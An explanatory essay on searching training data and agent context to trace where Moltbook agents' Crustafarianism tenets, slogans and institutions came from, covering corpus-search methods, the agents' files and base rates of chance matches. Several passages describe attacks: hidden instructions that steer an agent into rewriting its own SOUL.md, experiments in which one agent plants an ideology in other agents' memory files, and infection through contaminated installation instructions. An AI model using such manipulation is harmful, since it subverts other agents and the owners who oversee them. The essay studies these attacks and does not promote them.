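# Searching pretraining data for earlier versions of doctrines, slogans and institutions produced by AI agents

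## Why look in the training data for the source of an agent doctrine

Crustafarianism is a religion that AI agents published online at the end of January 2026. An AI agent is a program that gives a language model a goal, tools and a record of earlier steps, then carries out the actions the model's text calls for. These agents post on Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum where officially only agents can post and people can only read. ForkLog, a news site, dates Moltbook's launch to 29 January and the church's founding to the next day, but The Korea Daily's *AI creates a new religion on agent-only social platform* puts the launch on 28 January. Within days the religion had a website, a creation story, 64 "prophets", a growing scripture and five tenets. Its imagery of lobsters and moulting shells matches the mascot of OpenClaw, the software that most of the agents run on.

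*When the Parrots Built Their Own Church*, in the commentator's newsletter Hybrid Horizons, reports that agents on Moltbook also set up a nation-state, the Claw Republic, with a constitution. Scott Alexander's *Moltbook*, in Astral Codex Ten, compares the rate at which new micro-religions appeared there to the rate in early nineteenth-century New England.

People disagree about what to make of this. The owner of the founding agent wrote on X on 30 January that it had "designed a whole faith" while he slept. The greeting to the 256th member on the church's website reads "Not programmed. Not prompted. Chose." Hybrid Horizons argues instead that the agents were doing what language models always do, "completing patterns". *Let There Be Claws* (2026), a network study of Moltbook posts, found clusters of posts full of phrases like "eternal prompt" and "holy completion", and leaves open whether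 prompts, coordination among the agents, or both shaped them.

One can check part of the dispute over whether the agents made the doctrine or the model repeated what it had read. (The plural "agents" may be misleading, since *Mind Viruses* (2026) found that one agent wrote most of the Moltbook posts about the church.) A language model can draw only on what training left in it and the text in front of it as it writes. For an agent, that text includes its owner's instructions, the platform's files and other agents' posts. To investigate the training side, one can search the text developers use to train models for earlier versions of the doctrine.

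### The five tenets

The most direct source for the tenets is the church's website, Church of Molt. The wording below comes from a copy of the site whose chronicle ends on 1 February 2026.

1. "Memory is Sacred." The gloss begins "What is written persists. What is forgotten dies." Members should look after their memory as they would their shell.
2. "The Shell is Mutable." "You become who you choose to be", and growth means shedding the old self on purpose.
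3. "Serve Without Subservience." "Partnership, not slavery." The Claw, a sort of divine lobster, collaborates and does not submit.
4. "The Heartbeat is Prayer." Agents should check in and stay present, because "the rhythm of attention is the rhythm of life".
5. "Context is Consciousness." "Without context, there is no self", and an agent without memory is nothing.

Much of this is the vocabulary of agent software. An agent's context is the text its model can take into account at one time, and anything outside it is lost unless the agent has saved it to a file. The heartbeat is a timer that wakes an OpenClaw agent at regular intervals.

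Other published lists of the tenets differ. The file that agents install to join the church, hosted on the software directory ClawHub as *Church of Molt*, keeps "Memory is Sacred" and "Serve Without Subservience" but adds "Question Your Purpose" and "Build Meaningful Artifacts". RealClearReligion's *AI Agents Created Their Own Religion, Crustafarianism* (2026) includes "the congregation is the cache", meaning that one should learn in public. An early version of the text that joining agents received has "The Soul is Mutable", while the website has "The Shell is Mutable". Sources also disagree about the founder. The website credits an agent named Memeothy, whereas New Humanist's *Artificial intelligence agents seem to have created their own religion, Crustafarianism* credits RenBot, the "Shellbreaker", with five tenets, three shells, three rituals and 32 verses.

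"Memory is Sacred" appears in all of these lists, but other tenets vary. This affects a search, because an old page containing "the soul is mutable" would exactly match one version and only nearly match another.

### What a model reads, and how to search it

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining they gather a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text that comes mostly from the web. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words: "memory" may be a single token, while a coinage like "Crustafarianism" usually breaks into several. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to give more probability to the token that actually does. For a text of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, it lowers the quantity

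$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

When a sentence appears verbatim thousands of times in the corpus, training raises its probability, and the model may reproduce it whole. If an idea appears in thousands of different phrasings, no single phrasing becomes much more likely, but the model can easily express the idea in new words. A search for copied sentences will therefore miss much of what a model has learned.

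In post-training, developers use a smaller body of examples and feedback, the post-training data, to shape how the model answers. Examples that show an assistant how to talk about its own role may have influenced a tenet like "Serve Without Subservience" as much as any web page did, and a search of web text would not find them.

Some of this material is in open corpora, which are training corpora that anyone can download or search. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, released such corpora with its OLMo models. The best-known commercial models have closed training sets, which their developers have not released. Claude Opus 4.5, the Anthropic model whose abilities Alexander used to judge what Moltbook's agents could do, has a closed training set. Anyone who wants to know what such a model was trained on has to search an open corpus instead and hope that it overlaps with the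 closed one.

The simplest search looks for n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. A text of T tokens contains T − n + 1 of them. If each word counts as one token and punctuation is ignored, "Without context there is no self" has six tokens, so it contains five 2-grams, four 3-grams and one 6-gram. Short n-grams such as "there is no" recur by accident, so a match doesn't show that two texts share a source. Long ones seldom recur unless one text copies the other or both copy a third. Tools such as infini-gram can look up an n-gram of any length in an entire corpus.

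Exact matching fails as soon as somebody changes a word. BM25, a standard formula for ranking documents, is more forgiving. It scores a document D by the words it shares with the query Q, in whatever order they stand, and gives rare words more weight:

$$\text{score}(D,Q)=\sum_{q \in Q} \ln\left(1+\frac{N-n_q+0.5}{n_q+0.5}\right)\cdot\frac{f_q\,(k+1)}{f_q+k\left(1-b+b\,|D|/L\right)}$$

Here N is the number of documents in the corpus, n_q the number that contain the word q, f_q the number of times q occurs in D, |D| the length of D and L the average length. The constants k and b are usually about 1.2 and 0.75. The logarithm is large for rare words and close to zero for words that appear in nearly every document. The fraction rises with repetition but cannot exceed k + 1, which limits how much a page can raise its score by repeating one word. The term with b lowers the scores of long documents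 because they contain more words of every kind.

In a made-up corpus of a million documents, 900,000 contain "is", 50,000 contain "memory" and 5,000 contain "sacred". For the query "memory is sacred", the three words then have weights of about 0.1, 3.0 and 5.3. A page of average length that uses each word once scores 8.4. A page of the same length that has "memory" five times and "is" once, but never "sacred", scores 5.4. A page advising that whatever you write down is holy scores 0.1, all of it from "is", although it makes nearly the same point as the tenet. Finding that last page requires a method that compares meanings, usually using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words or passages so that similar meanings lie close together.

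### Precedent at three levels

A precedent is a text older than the agents' output that contains the same wording, the same claim or the same arrangement of parts. The date of the output therefore matters. The church's chronicle labels 30 January as Day 2, which puts the founding on 28 January, earlier than the date ForkLog gives. This discrepancy could determine whether a text from that week counts as a precedent, though it makes no difference for a text from 2015.

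A precedent for a doctrine's wording is an older text that contains the same words in the same order. For "Serve Without Subservience", a training manual for waiters would count if it contained that phrase, whatever it recommended.

A precedent at the level of claim states the same proposition in different words. For example, the tenet "Context is Consciousness", with its gloss that there is no self without memory, resembles John Locke's argument in the 1690s that personal identity reaches as far back as a person's consciousness of past actions. Locke's sentences share hardly any vocabulary with the tenet. The match is also partial, because Locke was explaining what makes someone the same person over time, while the tenet seems to equate consciousness itself with available text.

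A structural precedent has the same roles and parts as the doctrine. In "The Heartbeat is Prayer", a signal comes at fixed times, each member answers it with a short act of attention, and keeping up the rhythm sustains the member's life in the faith. The daily offices of a monastery have the same parts: a bell, set hours, a brief observance and a community that keeps them. A description of the offices need not use any of the tenet's words.

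A passage can match an earlier text in structure and wording but differ in what it claims. The Korea Daily describes the doctrine as mirroring the structure of Genesis 1, which is right for most of the website's creation story. A speaker gives a command, the thing commanded appears, and an onlooker finds it good and then separates one kind of thing from another (in the church's version, "the helpful from the hallucination"). But the opening, "In the beginning was the Prompt", follows the Gospel of John. Some of the wording also matches. The King James Bible and the church's text share the phrase "darkness was upon the face of the", followed by "deep" in the Bible and "context window" in the church's text. The claims have little in common, since the Bible passage is about the making of the world and the church's is about a user getting an answer from a chatbot.

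### Existence, membership and cause

Someone who says a model "got that from its training data" is claiming that an earlier text exists, that the text was in that model's training set, and that its presence there caused the output. Each of these claims can be true while the next is false, and they have to be tested with different methods.

| Question | Methods that address it | What the methods require |
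|---|---|---|
| Existence: is there an earlier text? | n-gram search, BM25, embedding search, ordinary web and library search | Any large body of text with reliable dates |
| Membership: was it in this model's training data? | The same searches, run on the model's own corpus; for a closed training set, release dates and tests of whether the model predicts the passage suspiciously well | The corpus itself, or indirect evidence |
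| Cause: did it bring about the output? | Training-data attribution, which estimates how much each training document contributed to an output; retraining without the document; rerunning the agents with other prompts | The model and its training data, or the means to repeat the agents' run |

OLMoTrace, a tool for the OLMo models, can directly check whether text was in a model's training data because it matches the model's answers against that data. Showing that a document caused an output is harder. It requires showing that the output would have been less probable if the developer had left the document out and otherwise trained the model in the same way. Searching can't establish this because it only compares texts and doesn't examine the model.

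The lobster lore of the agent software shows how much the answers can differ. The program was called Moltbot before it became OpenClaw, and a page of its documentation says the mascot shed its shell when the software took the name Moltbot on 27 January 2026: "New shell, same lobster soul." If the developers wrote the story down at the time of the renaming, it is slightly older than the church. Its content is close to that of "The Shell is Mutable", though it contradicts the variant with "Soul". So an earlier text probably exists. It was almost certainly not in the pretraining corpus of the models concerned, because a model such as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, cannot have trained on a page about events of the following January. The lore may still have caused the tenet if the agent had the software's files or its owner's lobster jokes in its context while writing.

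The evidence is stronger for the King James Bible. The text exists, and it is almost certainly in even a closed training set, because copies and quotations of it are all over the web. The seven shared words and the shared order of events make it hard to doubt that the text influenced the creation story. But nobody could sensibly name one web page as the source, because a great many pages carry the same verses.

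The source of "Memory is Sacred" is less clear. Even if a search found the phrase in an old blog post about diaries, and that post was in the model's training data, the model might not have got the phrase from it. Alexander suggests judging Moltbook posts by whether they have "real causes", meaning whether what an agent writes corresponds to a true state of affairs. An obvious candidate here is that agents do lose whatever they fail to write down. In the church's own chronicle, another agent remarks that the tenets are "actually good engineering advice". A model that had never seen the blog post could have come up with the phrase because agents lose information this way, provided it had also read enough religious prose to use the word "sacred".

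## Prompts, platform files and human operators as sources

An agent that posts about its memory on Moltbook has usually just read several files about its memory. Those files are part of its context, and anyone tracing a phrase like "Memory is Sacred" should search them before searching a corpus. The context is tiny compared with a corpus of trillions of tokens, so a long match there is much less likely to be a coincidence. The context also influences the post more directly, because the model computes every token it writes from that text.

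For some phrases, the context is the only possible source. Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, a philosopher's study of early Moltbook posts, notes that deployed models don't learn from use and that no major developer shipped a new version between the site's launch and 5 February 2026. Anything the agents wrote about Moltbook during that period therefore came from outside the model. Most of the models also had no training data on OpenClaw, which dates from November 2025. This argument applies only to subject matter specific to Moltbook and OpenClaw, since the models' training data included plenty about lobsters, prayer and memory.

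### What an agent has in front of it

OpenClaw keeps an agent's character in a text file called SOUL.md and loads it each time the agent wakes. OpenClaw's default *SOUL.md template* begins "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." It also includes the line "Each session, you wake up fresh" and describes the agent's files as its memory and "how you persist". Owners can replace this text with beliefs of their own. *When Agents Talk* (2026), a study of manipulation on Moltbook, concludes that the person who writes these files determines what the agent believes and which topics it takes up, though some owners leave it more latitude than others. But the owner may not have written the current text. Lewis notes that agents can edit their own SOUL.md, and that an attacker can steer an agent into editing it with instructions hidden in something it reads.

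Moltbook provides a file, skill.md, with rules for using the site and suggested topics such as "share something you helped your human with today". *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) covers 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from the site's first two weeks. "My human" and similar phrases fell in prevalence from 17.2% before an outage at the start of February to 4.4% after it, and Li attributes the phrases to skill.md. The suggestion Li quotes uses "your human", which an agent following it would naturally change to "my human", so a search of the agent's context has to allow for small changes in wording.

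Agents also read each other's posts. The seventh post on the site, by an agent called Dominus on 28 January at 20:34 UTC, says that its memory resets each session and that it has "continuity via files, not consciousness". Li dates the founding post of the Church of Molt to 20:40 UTC the next day, so the founding agent could have read Dominus's post before writing a creed about memory. Alternatively, both agents could have been paraphrasing the default SOUL.md.

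It is unclear how much agents take from such reading. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that taking part in Moltbook changed agents' writing only modestly, that direct interaction did not make agents more alike, and that no shared points of reference lasted. Individual ideas may still spread. In the laboratory experiments of *Mind Viruses*, one agent instructed to spread an ideology could get others to write it into their memory files. Agents without a task or identity were more susceptible, and a short warning in an agent's standing instructions made it almost immune. Whether a message becomes a source can therefore depend on the agent that reads it.

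An agent may also fetch web pages as it works. If the founding agent opened a Bible website just before writing its creation story, the story's resemblance to Genesis came from the agent's context, even though the same verses were in its training data. Only a record of the agent's tool calls, meaning the pages and programs it requested, would reveal this. Fetched material can also have lasting effects. *Mind Viruses* cites work on an attack that infects an agent's context and files as soon as the agent runs contaminated installation instructions. Such an agent's later posts are poor evidence of what its model would have written without the infection.

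Human operators can also be the source of an agent's post. An owner can ask an agent to post something, and for a while people could post without going through the agent. Li cites an investigation by the news site 404 Media, which found that an exposed database let anyone post as any agent. Some famous Moltbook posts are fakes. According to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, these include screenshots that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy quoted when he called the site "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent". If a phrase is known only from a screenshot, the first step is to check whether it was ever on the site.

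### Tracing a phrase back through the logs

The search has four steps.

1. Search all posts and comments for the phrase and its variants, and find the earliest match by timestamp.
2. Collect what the agent that posted it had in context at that moment: its files, the current version of skill.md, the posts in its feed, any pages it had fetched and its owner's messages.
3. Compare the phrase with all of this, at the levels of wording, claim and structure.
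4. Pass on to a corpus search only what the context does not supply.

In an example from Lewis's study, agents on Moltbook began in the last days of January to discuss software security in terms of *isnad*, the chain of narrators that Islamic scholars use to authenticate a hadith, a report about the Prophet Muhammad. The agent that popularised the idea was eudaemon_0, whose owner was building a security tool. But the related terms *ikhlas* (sincerity) and *riya* (acting for show) first appear in the logs on the morning of 29 January, in a comment by another agent, AI-Noon, which explained isnad in a later comment. AI-Noon served a Muslim Indonesian household in Singapore, and its files included Sufi teachings and prayer reminders. Within hours, eudaemon_0 was using AI-Noon's vocabulary.

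The agents' own credits would have pointed to the wrong origin. Of 4,618 later items by other accounts that mention isnad, 69% name neither agent, 1,431 name eudaemon_0 and 34 name AI-Noon. A corpus search can add fairly little. The model presumably knew about hadith scholarship from its training data, but the subject came up on a forum for software agents because of one family's religion.

An outsider can seldom complete the second step, because the owner's messages and the agent's tool calls stay on the owner's machine. Public logs contain what agents posted, and with some work an outsider can recover the default files, an old copy of skill.md and the posts that were already up.

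The logs are also incomplete, so the first occurrence in a searched copy may not be the first overall. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) uses a public archive that monitored the site from 28 January. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) compares several public datasets, including one with about 44,000 entries that stops on 31 January.

| Study | Dates covered (2026) | Posts | Comments | What could hide a first occurrence |
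|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis | 27 January – 8 February | 290,251 | 1,836,711 | The dataset lacks some items from at least one agent |
| Li | Launch – 10 February | 226,938 | 447,043 | The comments are 11.6% of those on the site |
| Zhang and colleagues | 28 January – 5 February | 137,485 | 345,580 | The archive has only 149 agents on 30 January |
| *Let There Be Claws* | 28 January – 8 February | 20,040 | 192,410 | At most 100 comments per post, and no replies to comments |

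### The lobster and the five tenets

The Church of Molt's lobster theme doesn't need a corpus search, because the renaming of the software already explains it. According to OpenClaw's lore page, the program began as a WhatsApp gateway called Warelay, then acquired a "space lobster" named Clawd, and became Moltbot after Anthropic objected to the old name on trademark grounds. It was renamed OpenClaw on 30 January. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a page by a Northeastern University group, also traces the name "moltbot" to a lobster's moulting. An earlier version of the lore page, from when the software was called Moltbot, lists "Crusty" among the names people proposed on the day of the first renaming. When the church opened on 29 January, two days after that renaming, its founder was running Moltbot and posting on a site called Moltbook.

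The name "Crustafarianism" appears to copy "Pastafarianism", the parody religion of the Flying Spaghetti Monster, whose name plays on Rastafarianism. Nothing in the software's lore explains that ending, so the corpus search should cover it. Similarly, the lore explains some of the tenets, and the rest need a corpus search.

| Tenet | What the default files and the software supply | What is left to look for |
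|---|---|---|
| Memory is Sacred | "These files are your memory"; "They're how you persist" | Calling memory sacred; treating forgetting as death |
| The Shell is Mutable | The moulting mascot; "This file is yours to evolve" | Shedding the old self as a religious duty |
| Serve Without Subservience | "Have opinions"; "Not a sycophant" | The wording; the contrast between partnership and slavery |
| The Heartbeat is Prayer | A timer called the heartbeat | Comparing a routine check to prayer |
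| Context is Consciousness | "Context" as a technical term | Equating it with consciousness |

This division assumes that the founding agent had the default files, but owners often replace them. Lewis checked the opening of the SOUL.md template in April and July 2026, so only the file's version history could confirm what it contained on 29 January.

An exact match with the template would not rule out a source in training data. Lewis reports that a person made OpenClaw by prompting an AI model to design it. If a model also drafted "You're becoming someone", the line may have precedents in that model's training data, and a corpus search should then start from the template's wording and date.

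The source of the creed's tone is harder to identify than the source of its subject. Lewis thinks that the agents' reflective voice comes more from OpenClaw's files than from training data, because people who discuss philosophy online mostly argue. Platformer, drawing on Scott Alexander, attributes it to the model, because copies of Claude that talk to each other have a documented tendency to drift towards consciousness and the nature of existence. *Mind Viruses* offers some support for Platformer's view. It describes an experiment in which a language model rewrote prompts over many generations so that they would spread better among agents. Talk of consciousness, persistence and resonance kept appearing in the prompts, largely regardless of which idea they were meant to spread. The experiment was separate from Moltbook, and the model had no Moltbook posts to imitate. It is therefore worth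 searching for the tone in training data, including post-training data.

### How much religion there was

Zhang and colleagues used keywords to assign posts and comments to ten social categories. Religion had 19,988 mentions, compared with about 100,000 each for governance and economy. They also counted 50 submolts (Moltbook's topic forums) related to religion. The most notable belonged to Crustafarianism, which has a lobster god named Lorb and a theology in which consciousness moults. That submolt had 51 subscribers and 153 posts, about 0.1% of the 137,485 posts in the archive.

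The existence of fifty forums doesn't show that there were fifty separate religions. The same study found that 47.3% of all submolts became inactive within an hour of their creation, and that 13.7% of agents showed signs of coordination, such as shared naming patterns or duplicate posts, consistent with one owner running several accounts. The paper describes religion on the site as emerging "organically", but keyword counts can't establish this because they don't show what owners had written in the agents' files.

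*Let There Be Claws* relied less on a chosen list of words. It represented posts as embeddings and grouped similar ones into topics, and so found the clusters of prompt-and-completion liturgy mentioned earlier. The study calls Crustafarianism a "viral template" but explicitly avoids claims about provenance, belief or intent, because the site's account verification was too weak to support them. Grouping posts this way still helps in the search for a source, because a cluster gives the searcher dozens of variants of a phrase, and the oldest may use words that nobody thought to look up.

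### Whether a person set up the church

The owner of the founding agent says that it devised the religion while he slept. Li thinks that a person was behind it, and the argument starts from timing. Moltbook's skill.md sets a minimum of four hours between an agent's checks of the site, so an agent running on its timer should post at fairly even intervals. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by their mean:

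$$\text{CoV} = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the gaps}}{\text{mean gap}}$$

Li treats accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1.0 as human-influenced. These groups made up 15.3% and 54.8% of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts.

Li then searched the logs for the earliest appearance of six viral themes. For Crustafarianism, Li used the keywords "crustafariani", "church of molt", "prophet" and "the claw". The first match was a post of 29 January that read, "The Church of Molt is open. 63 Prophet seats remain." Its author posted at irregular intervals. References to the religion fell from 0.51% of content before the outage to 0.18% after it, a 2.88-fold drop by Li's calculation. Li takes this as a sign that people had been sustaining the theme, because owners had to renew their agents' access by hand. Li also considers the post's deliberate absurdity typical of human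 writing.

I would not put much weight on the founder's irregular timing, because more than half of the accounts Li could classify were just as irregular.

Li stresses that none of the six themes came from a clearly autonomous account, but could classify only four of the originators. If 15.3% of accounts are autonomous, four accounts picked at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51).

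Posting times can also be irregular when nobody is directing what an agent posts. Lewis notes that an agent may answer a mention, run out of paid tokens, decide not to post, or stop because somebody closed the laptop it runs on. A hypothetical agent that posts exactly every four hours, except for one day when its laptop is off, could have gaps of 4, 4, 28, 4 and 4 hours. The mean gap is 8.8 hours and the standard deviation is 9.6, which gives a coefficient of variation of 1.09, so Li's method would count the agent as human-influenced.

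Two problems weaken the evidence from the outage. All six themes declined afterwards, by factors from 1.55 to 7.22, including the "my human" phrases that Li traces to skill.md, so fading novelty could explain much of the fall. The dates are also in doubt. Li's methods section puts the outage between 17:35 UTC on 31 January and 13:25 UTC on 3 February, which is nearly 68 hours, but Li calls it a 44-hour shutdown. The introduction dates the start to 1 February, which would fit 44 hours. On either dating, 2 February falls inside the outage, but Lewis and *Let There Be Claws* both quote posts from that day.

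Language models readily write absurd parody, and Li doesn't compare the post with anything a model wrote unprompted. Li acknowledges that the study has no posts of known origin to test its method on and can't tell manipulation from ordinary collaboration between an owner and an agent.

Lewis offers a better test of whether software sent a post, based on timing. eudaemon_0 once published two comments of 704 and 763 characters less than a thousandth of a second apart, which nobody could do by hand. The same check is worth running on the church's founder, but it would not show who had the idea, because an owner can write "start a religion" in a prompt and have the agent carry it out.

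The founding post announces a church that is already open, with one of its 64 seats apparently taken, so somebody or something must also have worked out the scheme beforehand. The forum's logs don't contain that earlier work, but the agent's session log up to that evening, including its owner's messages, would show how the scheme was developed. Without that log, some human prompting seems likely, but there is no good evidence that a person wrote the text.

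### A creed with a known source

*Project Sid* (2024) ran large groups of agents in the video game Minecraft. Their religion was Pastafarianism, which Bobby Henderson invented in 2005 to mock the teaching of intelligent design in schools. The creed was part of the set-up. Some agents were Pastafarian priests who preached heavily from the start of the simulation, so the other agents could pick it up from them.

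The researchers tracked the spread of Pastafarianism by keyword. They counted an agent that said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster" as a direct convert, and one that said only "pasta" or "spaghetti" as an indirect convert. Both groups grew steadily and were still growing after two hours. This measure could overcount converts, since an agent might mention spaghetti while talking about dinner. Agents could also go from non-convert to convert, or from indirect to direct, but never the reverse, so the total number of converts could not fall.

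Origins are much easier to trace in the experiment than on Moltbook, though, because the source of the agents' Flying Spaghetti Monster is known without searching a corpus. A corpus search might still help explain what converts added, because a model trained on text about Pastafarianism can supply doctrine that no priest mentioned.

### Searches of training data

None of the main studies of Moltbook's religion searched a pretraining corpus for earlier versions of an agent-made doctrine, though such a search may exist elsewhere. Li's keyword search and Lewis's word counts cover Moltbook's own logs. Zhang and colleagues ask whether the agents were coordinating around shared beliefs or "merely reproducing patterns from their training data", but do not answer the question.

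Lewis's explanation of the agents' reflective tone depends on first-person musing being rare in online philosophy, which anyone could check in an open corpus. Lewis also found the phrase "Ship of Theseus", Plutarch's puzzle about a ship whose planks are replaced one by one, in 858 Moltbook posts and comments. The puzzle is far older than any agent and is not in the passages of OpenClaw's files quoted above, so it is a good candidate for a corpus search.

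## Turning a creed or an institution into search queries

"Memory is Sacred" is the easiest tenet to search for because it appears in every published list of the church's beliefs. But an exact search for the phrase would miss any older text that makes the same point in other words or describes a religion with the same parts.

### The wording and its variants

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes a search engine that stores a corpus as tokens and counts a phrase by looking for the same tokens in the same order. The programs that split text into tokens usually give "Sacred" and "sacred" different tokens, so a search for one misses the other. Many also use one token for a word that follows a space and another for the same word at the start of a line. Curly and straight apostrophes differ too, so a search for "You're becoming someone", a line from OpenClaw's default SOUL.md,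 can miss copies that use the other kind.

Writers often change capitalization and punctuation when they repeat a tenet. *Moltbook: Social for a Different Species*, an essay in Washington University's magazine The Common Reader, quotes an agent that wrote "Memory is sacred, context is consciousness". The agent dropped most of the capitals and joined two tenets with a comma.

The searcher therefore has to write the variants out. The phrase has five likely capitalisations: "Memory is Sacred", "Memory Is Sacred", "Memory is sacred", "memory is sacred" and "MEMORY IS SACRED". Its first two words have four likely forms: "memory is", "memory was", "memories are" and "memories were", which makes 20 queries for one tenet. It is best to leave off the final full stop, because the shorter string also matches text with punctuation after it.

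The gloss needs its own queries. "What is written persists" and "What is forgotten dies" are longer than the tenet and less likely to turn up by chance. Liu and colleagues' engine can also retrieve documents that match a combination of phrases, such as ("memory is sacred" OR "memory is holy") AND ("forgotten dies" OR "written persists"). A page that matches both halves is much closer to the tenet than a page that contains only one of the phrases.

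### The claim in other words

Within a few weeks of the church's founding, people had reworded its tenets. The Sunday Guardian has "The shell is malleable" in its text and "The shell is mutable" in its list. *Chatbots created their own faith*, a column that relies on a summary by the chatbot Grok, has "Serve without enslavement". These texts were written too late to be precedents, but an older text could differ from a tenet just as much, and a list of spelling variants would not include "enslavement".

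A searcher should first state a creed's claims in plain sentences. "Memory is Sacred" and its gloss contain at least three: writing lasts, forgetting something amounts to its death, and looking after memory is therefore a religious duty. An archivist's handbook might argue for the first but not the third, so the searcher has to decide which claims an older text must contain to count as an earlier version. I would require the third, because without it the tenet is only advice about keeping notes.

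The next step is to put each sentence into words that an earlier writer might have used. An agent may write about its memory files, but a monk would have written about a chronicle, and a mourner about the names of the dead. Reasonable queries include "keeping the record is a holy duty" and "to forget the dead is to kill them a second time".

Anyone tracing the origins of the tenet "The Shell is Mutable" would want to know about Earthseed, the invented religion in Octavia Butler's novel *Parable of the Sower* (1993). Earthseed teaches that "God is Change", but a query containing "shell" or "mutable" could easily miss it. The query "Change is holy, and we should shape it" has a better chance of finding it.

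### The religion as a list of parts

A structural query describes roles and parts and leaves out specific imagery such as lobsters. The table uses ClawHub's *Crustafarianism*, a later version of the file for joining the church.

| Part | In Crustafarianism | Neutral description for a query |
|---|---|---|
| Founder and first followers | 64 prophets, with all the seats filled | A founder and a fixed number of early followers with titles |
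| Scripture | The Great Book, with more than 1,200 verses | A holy book that members go on writing |
| Numbered tenets | Five, which members recite together | A short numbered creed that members say aloud |
| Rite | The Claw Dance: raise the claws, click three times, pinch | A set sequence of gestures for greeting and welcome |
| Membership | An agent submits its name and a first verse | Newcomers join by adding a line to the scripture |

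The five parts in the first column are too general to identify a source. The Scout movement, for example, has a founder, a handbook, a numbered law, a salute and a promise that new members make. A search for all five would return texts about the Scouts, trade unions and most of the world's religions.

The last row is more useful because few organisations admit people by having them write scripture. The searcher should mark such unusual parts in advance and require a structural precedent to have at least one of them, because otherwise almost any religion will count.

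The words that agents use around the tenets can suggest further queries. One cluster of religious posts in *Let There Be Claws* has the keywords "robotheism, church, covenant, corrigibility". In AI safety research, corrigibility is a system's willingness to let people correct it. Many old sermons discuss covenants, so a document that discusses both covenants and corrigibility would be a far more specific match.

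### Constitutions and courts

Before searching for earlier versions of an institution, one has to establish which parts the agents wrote. The agents in *Emergence World* (2026), a simulated town, live under a constitution of five articles. The researchers wrote the original articles, and agents can propose amendments at the town hall. A precedent for "This Constitution is not final" would therefore be evidence of what the researchers had read, while only the amendments are evidence about the agents.

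The original text still makes a good worked example. Its first article contains the sentence "The Constitution exists to evolve alongside the agents it governs."

1. The exact query is that sentence.
2. A variant replaces "agents" with "people" or "citizens", since no eighteenth-century author would have written about agents.
3. The claim is that a constitution should change along with the people who live under it. Thomas Jefferson argued for something stronger in a letter to James Madison in 1789, in which he held that every constitution naturally expires after 19 years.
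4. The structure is a set of rules about who may propose a change, who votes and what they gain. *Emergence World* requires every agent to take part in town-hall proposals, which resembles compulsory voting in Australia.

*Can AI agents make law?* (2026), a study in which agents deliberate and draft a constitution for themselves, describes constitutions as setting out a government's powers and a community's rights and obligations. These parts are standard, so searching for them will return too many constitutions to be useful. The agents also draft "red lines", which make better queries because an unusual prohibition is easier to trace.

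Courts can be hard to find because agents may not call them courts. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) reproduces a Moltbook post of 7 February that proposes "the first complete legal system for autonomous AI agents", with a contract that holds a buyer's payment, arbitrators who put up their own money before settling a dispute, and a program that limits what agents can spend. The passage contains neither "court" nor "judge". A structural query would describe strangers who leave payment with a third party and paid judges who can lose a deposit. It would probably lead to Kleros, an online arbitration service from the late 2010s whose jurors stake digital tokens.

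The same study reproduces the coronation of "KingMolt" on 31 January, which opens with "HEAR YE, HEAR YE". Town criers' phrases like this are too common to trace. The distinctive details are that the king claims the throne by being first on the site's leaderboard and asks for upvotes as homage.

### How often a phrase turns up by chance

Suppose that a corpus has N tokens, that each word of a slogan is one token, and that the words occur with frequencies $p_1, p_2, \dots, p_n$. If words followed one another at random, the chance of finding the slogan at any given position would be the product of those frequencies. There are about N positions, so the expected count is

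$$E \approx N \cdot p_1 \cdot p_2 \cdots p_n.$$

Suppose "memory" makes up 1 token in 10,000, "is" 1 in 100 and "sacred" 1 in 100,000. Multiplying these gives 1 in 100 billion, so "memory is sacred" should occur about 46 times by chance in a corpus of 4.6 trillion tokens. Adding two more words with frequencies of 1 in 10,000 each divides the expected count by 100 million, to about 0.0000005.

The expected number of accidental matches also grows with the size of the corpus. With the same frequencies, the formula gives about 4 in the Pile, an open corpus of 380 billion tokens, and 30 in Dolma, which has 3 trillion. Rare words matter even more. If "serve" makes up 1 token in 10,000, "without" 1 in 1,000 and "subservience" 1 in 10 million (again made-up figures), the expected count of "serve without subservience" in 4.6 trillion tokens is about 0.05. A single match for that tenet would therefore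 be more surprising than dozens for "memory is sacred". OLMoTrace uses the same product of frequencies to select the most unusual matches.

Real counts of grammatical phrases are usually much higher than this, because words are not independent. "Is" follows a singular noun far more often than it follows a random word. Religious writing uses "memory" and "sacred" on the same page. People also quote one another, so one popular sentence can account for thousands of occurrences.

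A more accurate calculation uses the probability of each word given the words before it. Suppose "is" follows "memory" 1 time in 20, and "sacred" follows "memory is" 1 time in 20,000. The expected count then rises from 46 to 1,150. These numbers are also invented, but the size of the gap is realistic.

Measurements by Liu and colleagues illustrate how far off the simple formula can be. They took documents from outside the Pile's training portion and removed training documents that overlapped too heavily with them. At each token, they measured the longest run of preceding tokens that also occurs in the corpus. For at least half of the tokens, the run was six tokens or longer. Even if each of the six tokens were as common as 1 in 100, the formula would predict fewer than one occurrence of any given run in the 360 billion tokens they searched. A six-token match with the Pile is therefore quite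 normal for English prose.

### Control phrases

Since the formula can be wrong by such a large factor, it is better to measure how often comparable phrases, called controls, appear in the corpus. A control has the same length and grammar as the tenet, and its words are about as common, which the searcher can check by counting each word there. Controls for "Memory is Sacred" could come from three places.

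| Control | Examples | What its count measures |
|---|---|---|
| Slogans of human movements | "Property is theft"; "Black is beautiful" | How often a slogan appears when people really did repeat it |
| Freshly invented slogans | "Silence is Maintenance"; "Latency is Sorrow" | How often a slogan appears when its author has just made it up |
| The tenet with a word swapped | "Memory is seasonal"; "Weather is sacred" | How often the tenet's grammar and remaining words produce a match |

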